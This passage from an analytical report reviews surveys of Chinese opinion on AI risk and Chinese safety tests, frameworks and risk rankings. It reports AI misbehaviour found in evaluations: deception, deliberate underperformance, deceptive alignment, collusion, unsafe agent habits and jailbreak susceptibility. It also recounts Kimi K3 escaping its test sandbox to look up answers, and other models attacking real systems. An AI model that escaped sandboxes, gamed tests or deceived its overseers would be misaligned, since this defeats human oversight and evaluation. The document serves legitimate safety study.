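In the most comprehensive survey, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, on 18–20 April 2024. They recruited respondents through each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to current students, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan (US$0.42 to US$2.80) each.

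They translated many of their questions from American polls, especially one by the research group Rethink Priorities, so that readers could compare the answers. The other American figures below come from polls by YouGov, Ipsos and Monmouth University, and from a Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE. All of them date from 2022 or 2023.

| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
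| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree, 7% disagree | 35% see more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) |
| Pause large-scale AI worldwide for at least six months | 35% agree, 43% disagree | 58–61% for, 19–23% against (YouGov); 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities) |
| Worry about AI's effects on one's own life | 31% worried, 49% not | 72% worry little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% agree, 6% disagree | 82% agree (Harris-MITRE); 70% (Rethink Priorities); 55% want a federal agency to do it (Monmouth) |
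| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26% agree, 61% disagree | No equivalent |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% think extinction by AI very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% agree, 33% disagree | 67% think it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| Likeliest cause of human extinction | AI ranked last | AI ranked last (Rethink Priorities) |

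The published article's summary misprints two of these results, giving 31% for regulation and 7% for cooperation. The 61% who thought cooperation was necessary may include students who expect AI to be unsafe even if the two countries cooperate.

In the extinction ranking, misaligned AI came behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. A ninth question asked students which AI risk worried them most. Surveillance or loss of privacy was the most common answer, chosen by about 27%, and existential risk came second. The two results are compatible, because a student can think AI is unlikely to cause extinction and still consider extinction one of the worst things AI could do.

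Students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, so they had reason to doubt that they were anonymous and may not have answered frankly. Corvino and Li acknowledge that the support for regulation and cooperation matches the government's preferences. But students named surveillance as their main concern even though the Chinese state runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, which suggests that they were at least somewhat frank. American support for regulation is also high, so the 85% is not necessarily a result of fear.

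Corvino and Li conclude that the students worry less about AI than people in the United States and Europe do. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because fewer students than Americans said they were unworried about AI's effects on their own lives. The extinction figures aren't really comparable, because the Chinese question asked how worried people were, while the American figure is about likelihood.

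*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two American surveys that used the wording of the 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. In 2023, 70% of voters agreed with it, but in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Part of the gap between Tsinghua students and American adults may therefore come from comparing elite students with ordinary adults.

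Students are also a poor substitute for AI researchers. Many will never train a model, and they may know about AI's dangers only from the news. Technical knowledge could change their opinions in either direction. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students did, but fewer of them expected it to surpass people. Some of the respondents will eventually run laboratories or ministries, but their views in 2024 are weak evidence of what the current leaders think.

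### Whether to build strong AI, and whether to pause

Zeng Yi has twice surveyed groups closer to the field. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT, through an online questionnaire shared on WeChat. About 14% of respondents were AI scholars and another 15% developed AI technology. "Strong AI" meant AI that can do everything people can, including AI that surpasses people in every respect.

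About 77% of respondents said people should build strong AI, and 68% said it would pose an existential risk. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. When respondents described the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that people would be unable to control strong AI. AI specialists were somewhat less likely than others to see an existential risk.

The respondents included 63 people with honours from BAAI or Chinese professional societies. Of these, 72% (about 44 people) saw an existential risk, and 79% wanted strong AI built. They did not think strong AI was close. When they were asked what level of autonomous intelligence AI could reach by 2030, 21% said a fruit fly's at most, 16% said a rat's, and only 5%, or three people, said a human's. These answers may be the closest thing to a poll of senior Chinese AI scientists on existential risk, and they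 are more than five years old.

The difference between Zeng and Sun's 68% and the 17% of students in 2024 does not show that concern collapsed. Zeng and Sun asked whether *strong* AI posed a risk, so respondents could say yes without expecting anyone to build it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could also give the same answer as someone who put it at 90%.

Zeng and Sun also found that 89% of respondents expected strong AI at some point. The most popular date was 2050, followed by "after 2120", and the 89% is the total for all the dates on offer. Corvino and Li misread it as meaning that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120, which makes the respondents look far more sceptical than they were.

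Within a week of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, Zeng and his colleagues surveyed 566 people online. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports the results. About 27% supported the letter's proposed pause, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause would not work. The combined support of 33% is close to the 35% among students a year later and well below the American figures. But the American results in the table cover only support and opposition, so they don't show how many Americans doubted that a pause would work.

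The same survey found that 91% of respondents favoured a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. Among people who worked on large models, 81% supported the framework, while about 46% opposed the pause. The framework was evidently more popular than the pause, but it was also easier to support because the question did not specify what the framework would forbid or who would pay for it.

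Of the 566 people who answered this online survey, 92% already knew about giant AI models, but Henshall (2023) described it in Time magazine as a survey of "the Chinese public".

### Polls of the wider public

In March 2024, a poll by the state-backed news site The Paper found that 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. *The State of AI Safety in China* points out that no Chinese poll available by then had a fully representative sample, and that this one did not define "loss of control". Without a definition, respondents could have been thinking of a machine takeover or of fake videos spreading faster than the police could act.

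*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) gives a very different impression. It compares how 60 Chinese and 52 German participants rated statements about AI in ten years' time, on scales running from negative to positive values. For AI that "can no longer be controlled", the average risk rating was 6.7% among the Chinese and 70.4% among the Germans. The Chinese participants also leaned towards thinking this unlikely, while the Germans were evenly balanced between likely and unlikely. The study is too small to establish what people in either country think.

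All of these results predate 2025 and the AI agents that have since alarmed researchers. Newer surveys asked about other things. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* cites a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks. This confirms that Chinese optimism has lasted, but people who gave that answer can still fear a small chance of catastrophe.

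*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers attitudes to military AI in nine countries, with about 830 to 950 Chinese answers to each question. Chinese respondents averaged 5.49 on a seven-point scale when asked whether machines must never decide life and death without human control. They also rated a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved 4.98 out of 7 for appropriateness. They may have thought of the enemy units as equipment. Or some people may agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which would inflate support for almost anything in such polls.

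### Researchers who trained in China or Asia

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed authors at leading AI conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the first round, conducted in 2016 with 352 researchers. Respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 28 years among those who had been undergraduates in China and 76 years among those who had been undergraduates in the United States.

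Twenty-eight years from 2016 is 2044, almost exactly Huang Tiejun's date for AGI. The result also conflicts with the impression from more recent speeches that Chinese experts expect human-level AI later than Americans do. Company founders who speak publicly may be unusual in both countries. But Grace and colleagues inferred nationality from where respondents did their undergraduate studies, so a Tsinghua graduate at Google would have counted as Chinese, and many of their Asian respondents worked or studied abroad.

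The October 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from 18,459 working email addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) breaks the answers down by region but not by country. People who had studied in Asia again expected human-level AI sooner. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, compared with 5% among people who had studied in North America or Europe.

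This gap overstates how much the groups disagree. A broader question asked all respondents to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% for both Asia and North America, and the Asian group gave more weight to an extremely good one (15% against 10%). People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

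People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as researchers overall, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the headline results slightly underrepresent them. The survey can't provide a figure for China because "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea, but it is evidence against the idea that researchers from the region generally dismiss extinction risk. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the FAQ still lists its results as "coming soon".

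### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

The most recent study with evidence about Chinese researchers, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), is based on long interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many participants worked at leading American companies and universities, and the study's category of "frontier AI company" covered five Western companies and no Chinese ones.

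One participant, a professor from China, had raised the idea of an intelligence explosion on the Chinese social media site Weibo. The professor said that people there "don't think it's possible" and "think it's years ahead", and that Chinese AI companies focus on applications that make money. Other participants who knew Chinese research communities also reported widespread scepticism. Field and colleagues warn that "limited data makes international perspectives speculative".

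The warning is justified because the professor was describing other people's opinions, and Weibo users are not a sample of AI researchers. Thinking something is impossible is also different from thinking it is years away. The professor did not share the general disbelief, and predicted that once AI could do research, companies would try to remove the humans "by all means".

It is also unclear whether the scepticism is specific to China. European participants described similar scepticism, and American academics were more doubtful than people at the leading companies. One participant said that academics who discuss such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The divide may be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. The interviews are already dated as evidence about Chinese companies, since a year later Zhipu AI assigned most of a large fundraising round to recursive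 self-improvement.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

If some Chinese researchers do worry less, it may be because they have not come across the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a version of this idea on 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The concept extends Bengio's point about self-preservation to other aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources.

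The less familiar people were with the term, the more likely they were to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", 15% thought that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Teaching people the concepts would not necessarily make them worried. The worry may come first, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who need the vocabulary for their work and probably chose it because they were concerned. Field also gave participants a short text to read, which for some was about AI risk, and their opinions barely changed.

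The finding is also hard to apply to China because Field emailed mostly authors from one international conference, only about 10% replied, and the published results aren't broken down by country. The questions also tested knowledge of English jargon. Some of Zeng and Sun's respondents feared that strong AI would compete with people for resources and that humans could not constrain it. That is close to instrumental convergence, but a researcher who reached the idea in Chinese, without learning the English term, would have been counted as unfamiliar with it. A Chinese researcher may also know the arguments well and still expect AGI to be decades away.

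### The missing survey

We found no large survey of AI researchers in China on catastrophic risk. One may exist in Chinese or internally at an institution, but the studies above are not a substitute for it.

Anyone surveying AI researchers in mainland China and Hong Kong would first have to decide whom to count. Lists of conference authors are convenient, but they omit engineers who publish little, including some who build the most capable models, and include many Chinese citizens who work abroad. Sampling people by where they currently work would be better, but companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would have to let their staff answer. People already interested in safety would probably be the most willing to reply.

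The wording would need as much care as the sample. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of AI in China, includes a questionnaire asking how probable it is that AI will contribute to "harm of people at large in the mid-term". Someone thinking of unemployment and someone thinking of extinction could give the same answer. A question about *shikong* would be just as ambiguous unless it described a specific situation, such as an AI system that people could no longer shut down. It should also ask for a probability and specify a time period.

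The hardest problem in these surveys and interviews is getting candid answers. Researchers are probably more willing to speak openly about extinction than about whether the regulator is testing for the wrong dangers or an employer has hidden a bad result. Paying respondents through WeChat would make candid answers less likely, and having a foreign sponsor might too.

Pollsters have a partial remedy called a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single statement. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive one. The method needs a large sample because this estimate is much less precise than the answer to a direct question, and the number of people in China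 who work on frontier models is limited.

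## What Chinese safety research and model tests show

A paper or a set of model tests takes months of work, so research is better evidence of concern than a speech or a signed statement. But researchers also choose subjects they can get funded and published, which may not be the ones that worry them most.

### Counting safety papers

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that. The total was roughly 130 papers. Concordia AI included preprints and counted only papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It covered only work on large models and on AI for scientific research, and left out topics such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

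Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, was the most common subject. Others included making a model forget dangerous material, hiding "backdoors" in agents, and the misuse of AI in chemistry. A group at Tianjin University wrote tests for power-seeking and self-awareness. Very little of the research covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly because the count excluded the smaller models that researchers often use for that work.

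The same report identified 11 key research groups. Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually direct the research, and counted a group if one of these authors had at least three papers. Its previous list had 13 groups but a much lower threshold for inclusion. Most of the 11 were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. Some are Chinese only in a loose sense. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's safety papers came from staff in the United States.

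These numbers can't show how much Chinese researchers prioritise safety, because Concordia AI counted only safety papers, not all Chinese AI papers. Research on large models grew overall after ChatGPT, so the number of safety papers could have risen while their share of the total stayed the same or fell. The numbers also predate DeepSeek's reasoning models, and Concordia AI released a new edition of the survey in July 2026.

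The researchers' standing is more informative than the number of papers. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one senior author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2% of the field by citations. Such scientists can choose their subjects, so they evidently consider AI safety respectable. Zeng Yi's group has made a longer commitment. The group's *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 21 authors at several overlapping Beijing institutes, including the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's word for aligning AI far more capable than people.

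Even so, a university paper on deceptive models doesn't show how much Alibaba or Moonshot spends on the problem, or what the paper's authors privately believe. Someone who studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, may have chosen the topic because it produces quick results and attracts many readers.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework that divides risks into four categories: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks such as AI agents colluding to defraud people. Their second version sets red lines for hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

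A red line in the framework is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. To draw a yellow line, an assessor specifies where the model runs, who or what would cause the harm, and which ability would make it possible. For example, a model that can correct mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure is more worrying if strangers can download it than if a few vetted scientists use it under supervision.

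The assessor then puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release a green model as usual and keep monitoring it, while a yellow or red model calls for tighter protections or a halt.

A test measures only the ability. The assessor has to judge the other two parts of the threat, so two careful assessors could give a model the same score but put it in different zones.

The framework is even harder to apply to open-weight models, because it often assumes that a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu AI published a companion to address this problem, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argues that the warning level should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards unintentionally,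 and a person who removes them on purpose can share the altered model with others. It also adds a fourth consideration, society's resilience to the harm.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is hard to accept, because a model running on thousands of private computers is harder to stop than one on a single company's servers. The Ditchley signatories wanted every copy to be shut down, which nobody could do with an openly released model. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if evidence appears, but by then nobody could withdraw the models that provided it.

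Zhipu AI's business includes releasing open-weight models, so it has an interest in a document that describes the benefits of openness at length before turning to the risks. Its involvement is still a step forward. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had criticized leaders at Zhipu AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for talking about existential risk without producing quantitative safety plans. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and is a strict judge, but the criticism was fair. However, the new document is guidance for developers in general and doesn't bind Zhipu AI as the company policy it promised in Seoul would.

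### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) applied the first version of the framework to 18 models. Eight came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The researchers began with 12 standard tests of general abilities, such as coding and mathematics, and then examined seven areas of risk. In the hacking tests, a model had to find text hidden on a server, or analyse a software flaw and develop a working attack. In biology, it had to find errors in laboratory procedures, and the researchers recorded how often it refused dangerous questions. To measure persuasion, they had models try to change the opinions of people and other models. To test for deception, they checked whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure, or did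 badly on purpose to hide their abilities.

None of the 18 models crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas with tests of 13 newer models.

| Risk area | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | All models green | Models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long plans |
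| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
| Deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Training data with only 1–5% bad examples made models dishonest on unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | Agents picked up unsafe habits as they added memories and tools |
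| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | Not updated |

On self-replication, most of the 2025 models were green and a few reasoning models were yellow.

These results are less reassuring than they look. The 2025 report describes them as covering "all recent frontier AI models", but its list includes OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, not the larger models those companies already sold. It also includes Chinese and American models that were not frontier models and were small enough to run on a good home computer.

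The green result for uncontrolled AI research is misleading for a different reason. The test measured whether models pretended to share their developers' goals while pursuing others, but a model could pass and still be able to run AI research without supervision. Liu and colleagues list the same test more accurately as an evaluation of deceptive alignment.

The update also left out biology and chemistry, the areas where the first report's conclusions had been least certain. It covered eight models from six Chinese companies, but none from DeepSeek. Neither round included a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models and whose director, Zhou Bowen, co-wrote the update.

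Liu and colleagues found that models' hacking attempts often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because the models rarely recovered from a mistake. This result quickly went out of date. Six months later, Zhipu AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability.

Perhaps the most useful part of the update is its work on remedies, though some of them failed. Reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against the unsafe habits they had picked up. A training method reduced by up to 62% how far persuasion shifted models' opinions. This may help when agents deal with each other, but it wouldn't protect a person talking to a persuasive chatbot.

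In the 2025 report, newer models tended to have lower safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion. This trend runs counter to Zhou's AI-45° Law, which the researchers cite as their guide.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the Shanghai findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs", and took this as a sign that Chinese and Western safety researchers care about the same things. They do seem to, but part of the similarity comes from shared tools, which often produce similar results. The Shanghai team ran some of its tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and cited work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google when it introduced the risks. The team's choice of tests is still evidence of shared concerns, since nobody required a state-backed Chinese laboratory to test models for deception or for sabotage of their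 makers' goals.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

The Shanghai reports each describe risks at one point in time. To follow risks over time, Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform in November 2025. It covers hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control across 15 Chinese and foreign developers. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report.

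Each model gets a capability score and a safety score in each area, based on existing tests. The capability tests include questions about cyberattacks and exercises in biology. The safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. A Risk Index combines the two scores, so models that can do more harm and have weaker safeguards are rated riskier.

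OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk in all four areas throughout the year. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early in hacking, biology and chemistry, then fell. The risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply in Grok, an American model. The clearest gap therefore separated OpenAI and Anthropic from the other developers, rather than American developers from Chinese ones. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, although their safeguards in biology were noticeably worse.

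Those safeguards are poor across much of the industry. In one biology test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Meanwhile, four models were better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Concordia AI reported that over a year the Risk Index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemistry. The index tracks the highest value any model has reached so far, so it can never fall. One badly protected model can raise it permanently, even if every other developer improves. This makes the index useful for monitoring the worst model on the market, but a poor guide to how the typical company is doing.

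A deeper problem with the loss-of-control score is that it relies on indirect evidence. One of the tests behind it measures honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning sign. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on this test, and 30% scored below 50. A dishonest model would be harder to supervise, but an agent that reported all its actions truthfully could still act too fast for anyone to step in.

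In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A plausible technical reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for a weapon and can check whether it did. The official tests for chatbots also give Chinese companies practice at training models to refuse. When an agent goes wrong on its own, there is no harmful request to refuse.

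Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. The following month it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models had improved a great deal by then, particularly at hacking. But the increase may partly reflect changes in how the new version measures risk, so comparing it with the previous year's percentages would be unwise.

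Concordia AI does advocacy and also works with companies in the industry it monitors, including Zhipu AI. Its finding that the safest models were American is its most credible, because it helps neither those companies nor the case Concordia makes abroad.

### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and has tested models for longer than Concordia AI. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, reviewed three Chinese testing programmes and found that CAICT's was clearly the best at publishing regular updates.

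In July 2025 CAICT released test results for 15 models used for coding: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", its safest category. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT reported later that year that most of the coding models it had tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

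These are harsh results for a state-affiliated body to publish about leading Chinese companies, but most don't name the model, which makes them far less useful. A hospital choosing a coding model can learn that some popular Chinese models are dangerous but not which ones, and outside researchers can't repeat a test on a model they can't identify. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one unnamed domestic reasoning model rose by 200% when people tried to trick it. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

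CAICT probably keeps the models anonymous to encourage companies to take part. It relies on them to register for testing, as it invited them to do again in 2026, and fewer would register if a bad result meant public embarrassment. Developers know which model is theirs, so the arrangement may well help them fix problems, but it puts no pressure on those that don't try.

CAICT sometimes names the models it tests. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning steps of DeepSeek's R1 fell into sensitive categories. It called this a new kind of "content security risk", a label that could cover political content as well as dangerous instructions.

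In early 2026, Concordia AI noted that CAICT had considerably expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks. The 2026 tests also cover AI in smartphones and how far AI can write code on its own. CAICT said it would give certificates to participating companies and publicise the results. Publicising them would be a real improvement if CAICT named the models that did badly as well as those that passed.

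### Who tested Kimi K3

In August 2026, news outlets reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left its test environment and looked up the answers online, without attacking anyone. An American company, Frontier Security, ran the test independently, using free software from the British government's AI Security Institute (Insurance Journal, 2026). Several reports mentioned the institute, which made it easy to conclude wrongly that British officials had run the test.

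The institute called the claims about its software inaccurate and irresponsible, and said that users are responsible for setting it up properly, according to the Chinese technology report *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026). Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings. Both have a stake in the dispute, since the institute wants people to trust its software and a security start-up benefits from an alarming discovery.

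Frontier Security has weaker evidence for its broader conclusion, that Kimi K3 lacks safeguards that other advanced models usually have, than for the finding itself. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in similar incidents over the previous weeks, and some had gone on to attack real systems. To show that Kimi K3 was worse, the company would need to test several developers' models in the same faulty set-up.

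Moonshot declined to comment when 每日经济新闻 asked about the test for its article *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). The newspaper reported the incident openly but reassured readers that Chinese models were much less capable of cyberattacks than the leading American ones.

### Government tests and "Red Lines"

The British institute did test Kimi K3, but in a separate exercise with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. That finding was welcome both to the US government, which oversees CAISI and wants American AI to stay ahead, and to a Chinese newspaper with a worrying story to balance. Britain's participation and the two bodies' technical expertise make the result more reliable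 than most.

Models behind the frontier can still be harmful, though. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the British institute had also found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models narrowed during the year. The institute based this partly on Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Clark's company sells closed models and benefits when people worry about open ones, but the finding was the institute's.

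The most critical outside assessment, *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), examined systems from seven Chinese developers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Daniel Remler used to work on AI policy at the US State Department, and Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of work on AI risk, supported his report. He writes explicitly about threats to American national security, so he counts Chinese military power and industrial success as dangers, alongside hacking and biological weapons.

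Remler argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. He is right, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not a better one exists. The Shanghai researchers apply the same principle, since their red and yellow lines mark fixed levels of danger rather than a model's rank among its competitors.

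He also reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is consistent with the weak safeguards that CAICT and Concordia AI found in many models, although we can't tell from a ratio how often either set of agents failed. Much of the rest of his case is about matters the Chinese tests don't cover, such as foreign dependence on Chinese technology and the models' loyalty to the Party line, which he finds is deepening with every release.

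Remler's account of Chinese safety work is much less convincing. He writes that China's governance of AI "is not about safety in the Western sense" and that it serves political control. That describes a good part of the official rules, but not the tests in Shanghai for deception and manipulation, which have no obvious use to a censor, or CAICT's warnings about hacking.

Remler also complains of an "analytical vacuum" in the policies of the United States and its allies, and points out that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all late. Better American testing would help, but Chinese laboratories have already published results on many of the models that worry him. Many of the weights are free to download, so his government could check those results at little cost by running the same tests.

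## Which security dangers Chinese experts put first

Chinese think tanks and security bodies have mostly treated political content, cyberattacks and unreliable agents as more urgent than loss of control. Their reports are useful evidence of priorities because a ministry or standards committee has to decide which dangers get staff and rules, while a speaker can list many without ranking them. Those priorities also reflect each institution's job, so an intelligence agency is likely to emphasize espionage.

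### How CAICT ranks the risks

On 24 November 2025 CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank that also tests models, published a report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT singled out "frontier risks" in the models themselves, naming "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. Its example of self-awareness was AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. That is weak evidence, because programs don't need to be aware of anything to exchange data in a code that people can't follow.

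To decide how urgently the government should act on a risk, CAICT considers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Chatbots in certain industries leaking data |
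| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI becoming self-aware or escaping control |
| Low | Limited | Not specified | Proof of concept | AI applications in emerging fields |

A chatbot that leaks data ranks above a possible catastrophe because two of the three variables, near-term likelihood and technological maturity, favour dangers that already exist. Loss of control is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so the same fact lowers its ranking twice. An insurer would instead multiply the harm by its probability, and a small chance of an enormous loss could then outweigh a near-certain minor one.

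The ranking makes more sense as a work plan for regulators than as a judgement of how dangerous each risk is. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, which is reasonable if AGI is far away. In a December 2025 lecture reported by Concordia AI, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua said truly autonomous, adaptive AGI would take 15 to 20 years. But CAICT raises a risk's priority only as the technology matures. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, loss of control could become a high priority after the time to prepare has passed.

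Fang Binxing, the engineer who warned about agents overstepping their authority, helped develop another method. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, divides risks into those inside a model and those that come from its use. AI and human experts together break down real security incidents, then grade the risks high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD, a scheme that security engineers devised for software flaws. DREAD considers factors such as how much damage a flaw could do and how many people it would affect. The method works well for dangers that have already caused incidents, but past incidents provide little evidence for grading a catastrophe that has never happened.

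Other experts close to the state put more emphasis on loss of control. In a 2025 interview covered by AI Safety in China, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, stressed two global dangers. One was people losing control of self-learning AI, and the other was great powers misjudging each other because AI adds uncertainty. In the same month as CAICT's report, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge called for agreement on "uncontrollable risks" to human survival. They published through the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so its experts seem to have cared more about these risks than the officials on stage did.

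### Political content and social stability

State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six major AI risks in the CAC's journal in September 2026. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), he first warned that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He feared that hostile forces would use it to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk. The other five risks were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, algorithms that make decisions in "social governance", and military AI. Martin's report of the list doesn't include loss of control, although the CAC named it as a core risk in a new framework the next day.

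Chen's fear has a technical basis. Propaganda accounts that post identical messages are easy to filter out, but Cowhig, who translated Chen's article, says the newer worry is networks that produce persuasive, varied and apparently human comments at industrial scale. Chen had similar priorities in an earlier article for the CAC's journal, which called online rumours the most prevalent hazard, according to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*.

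The standards committee TC260 gives political content a similar place in the emergency guide it issued in September 2025. The guide covers content security incidents, data security incidents and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the most serious level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the level below. The guide does not mention loss of control, but its examples of content incidents include a chatbot that teaches hacking.

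CAICT found that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests tend to focus on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values.

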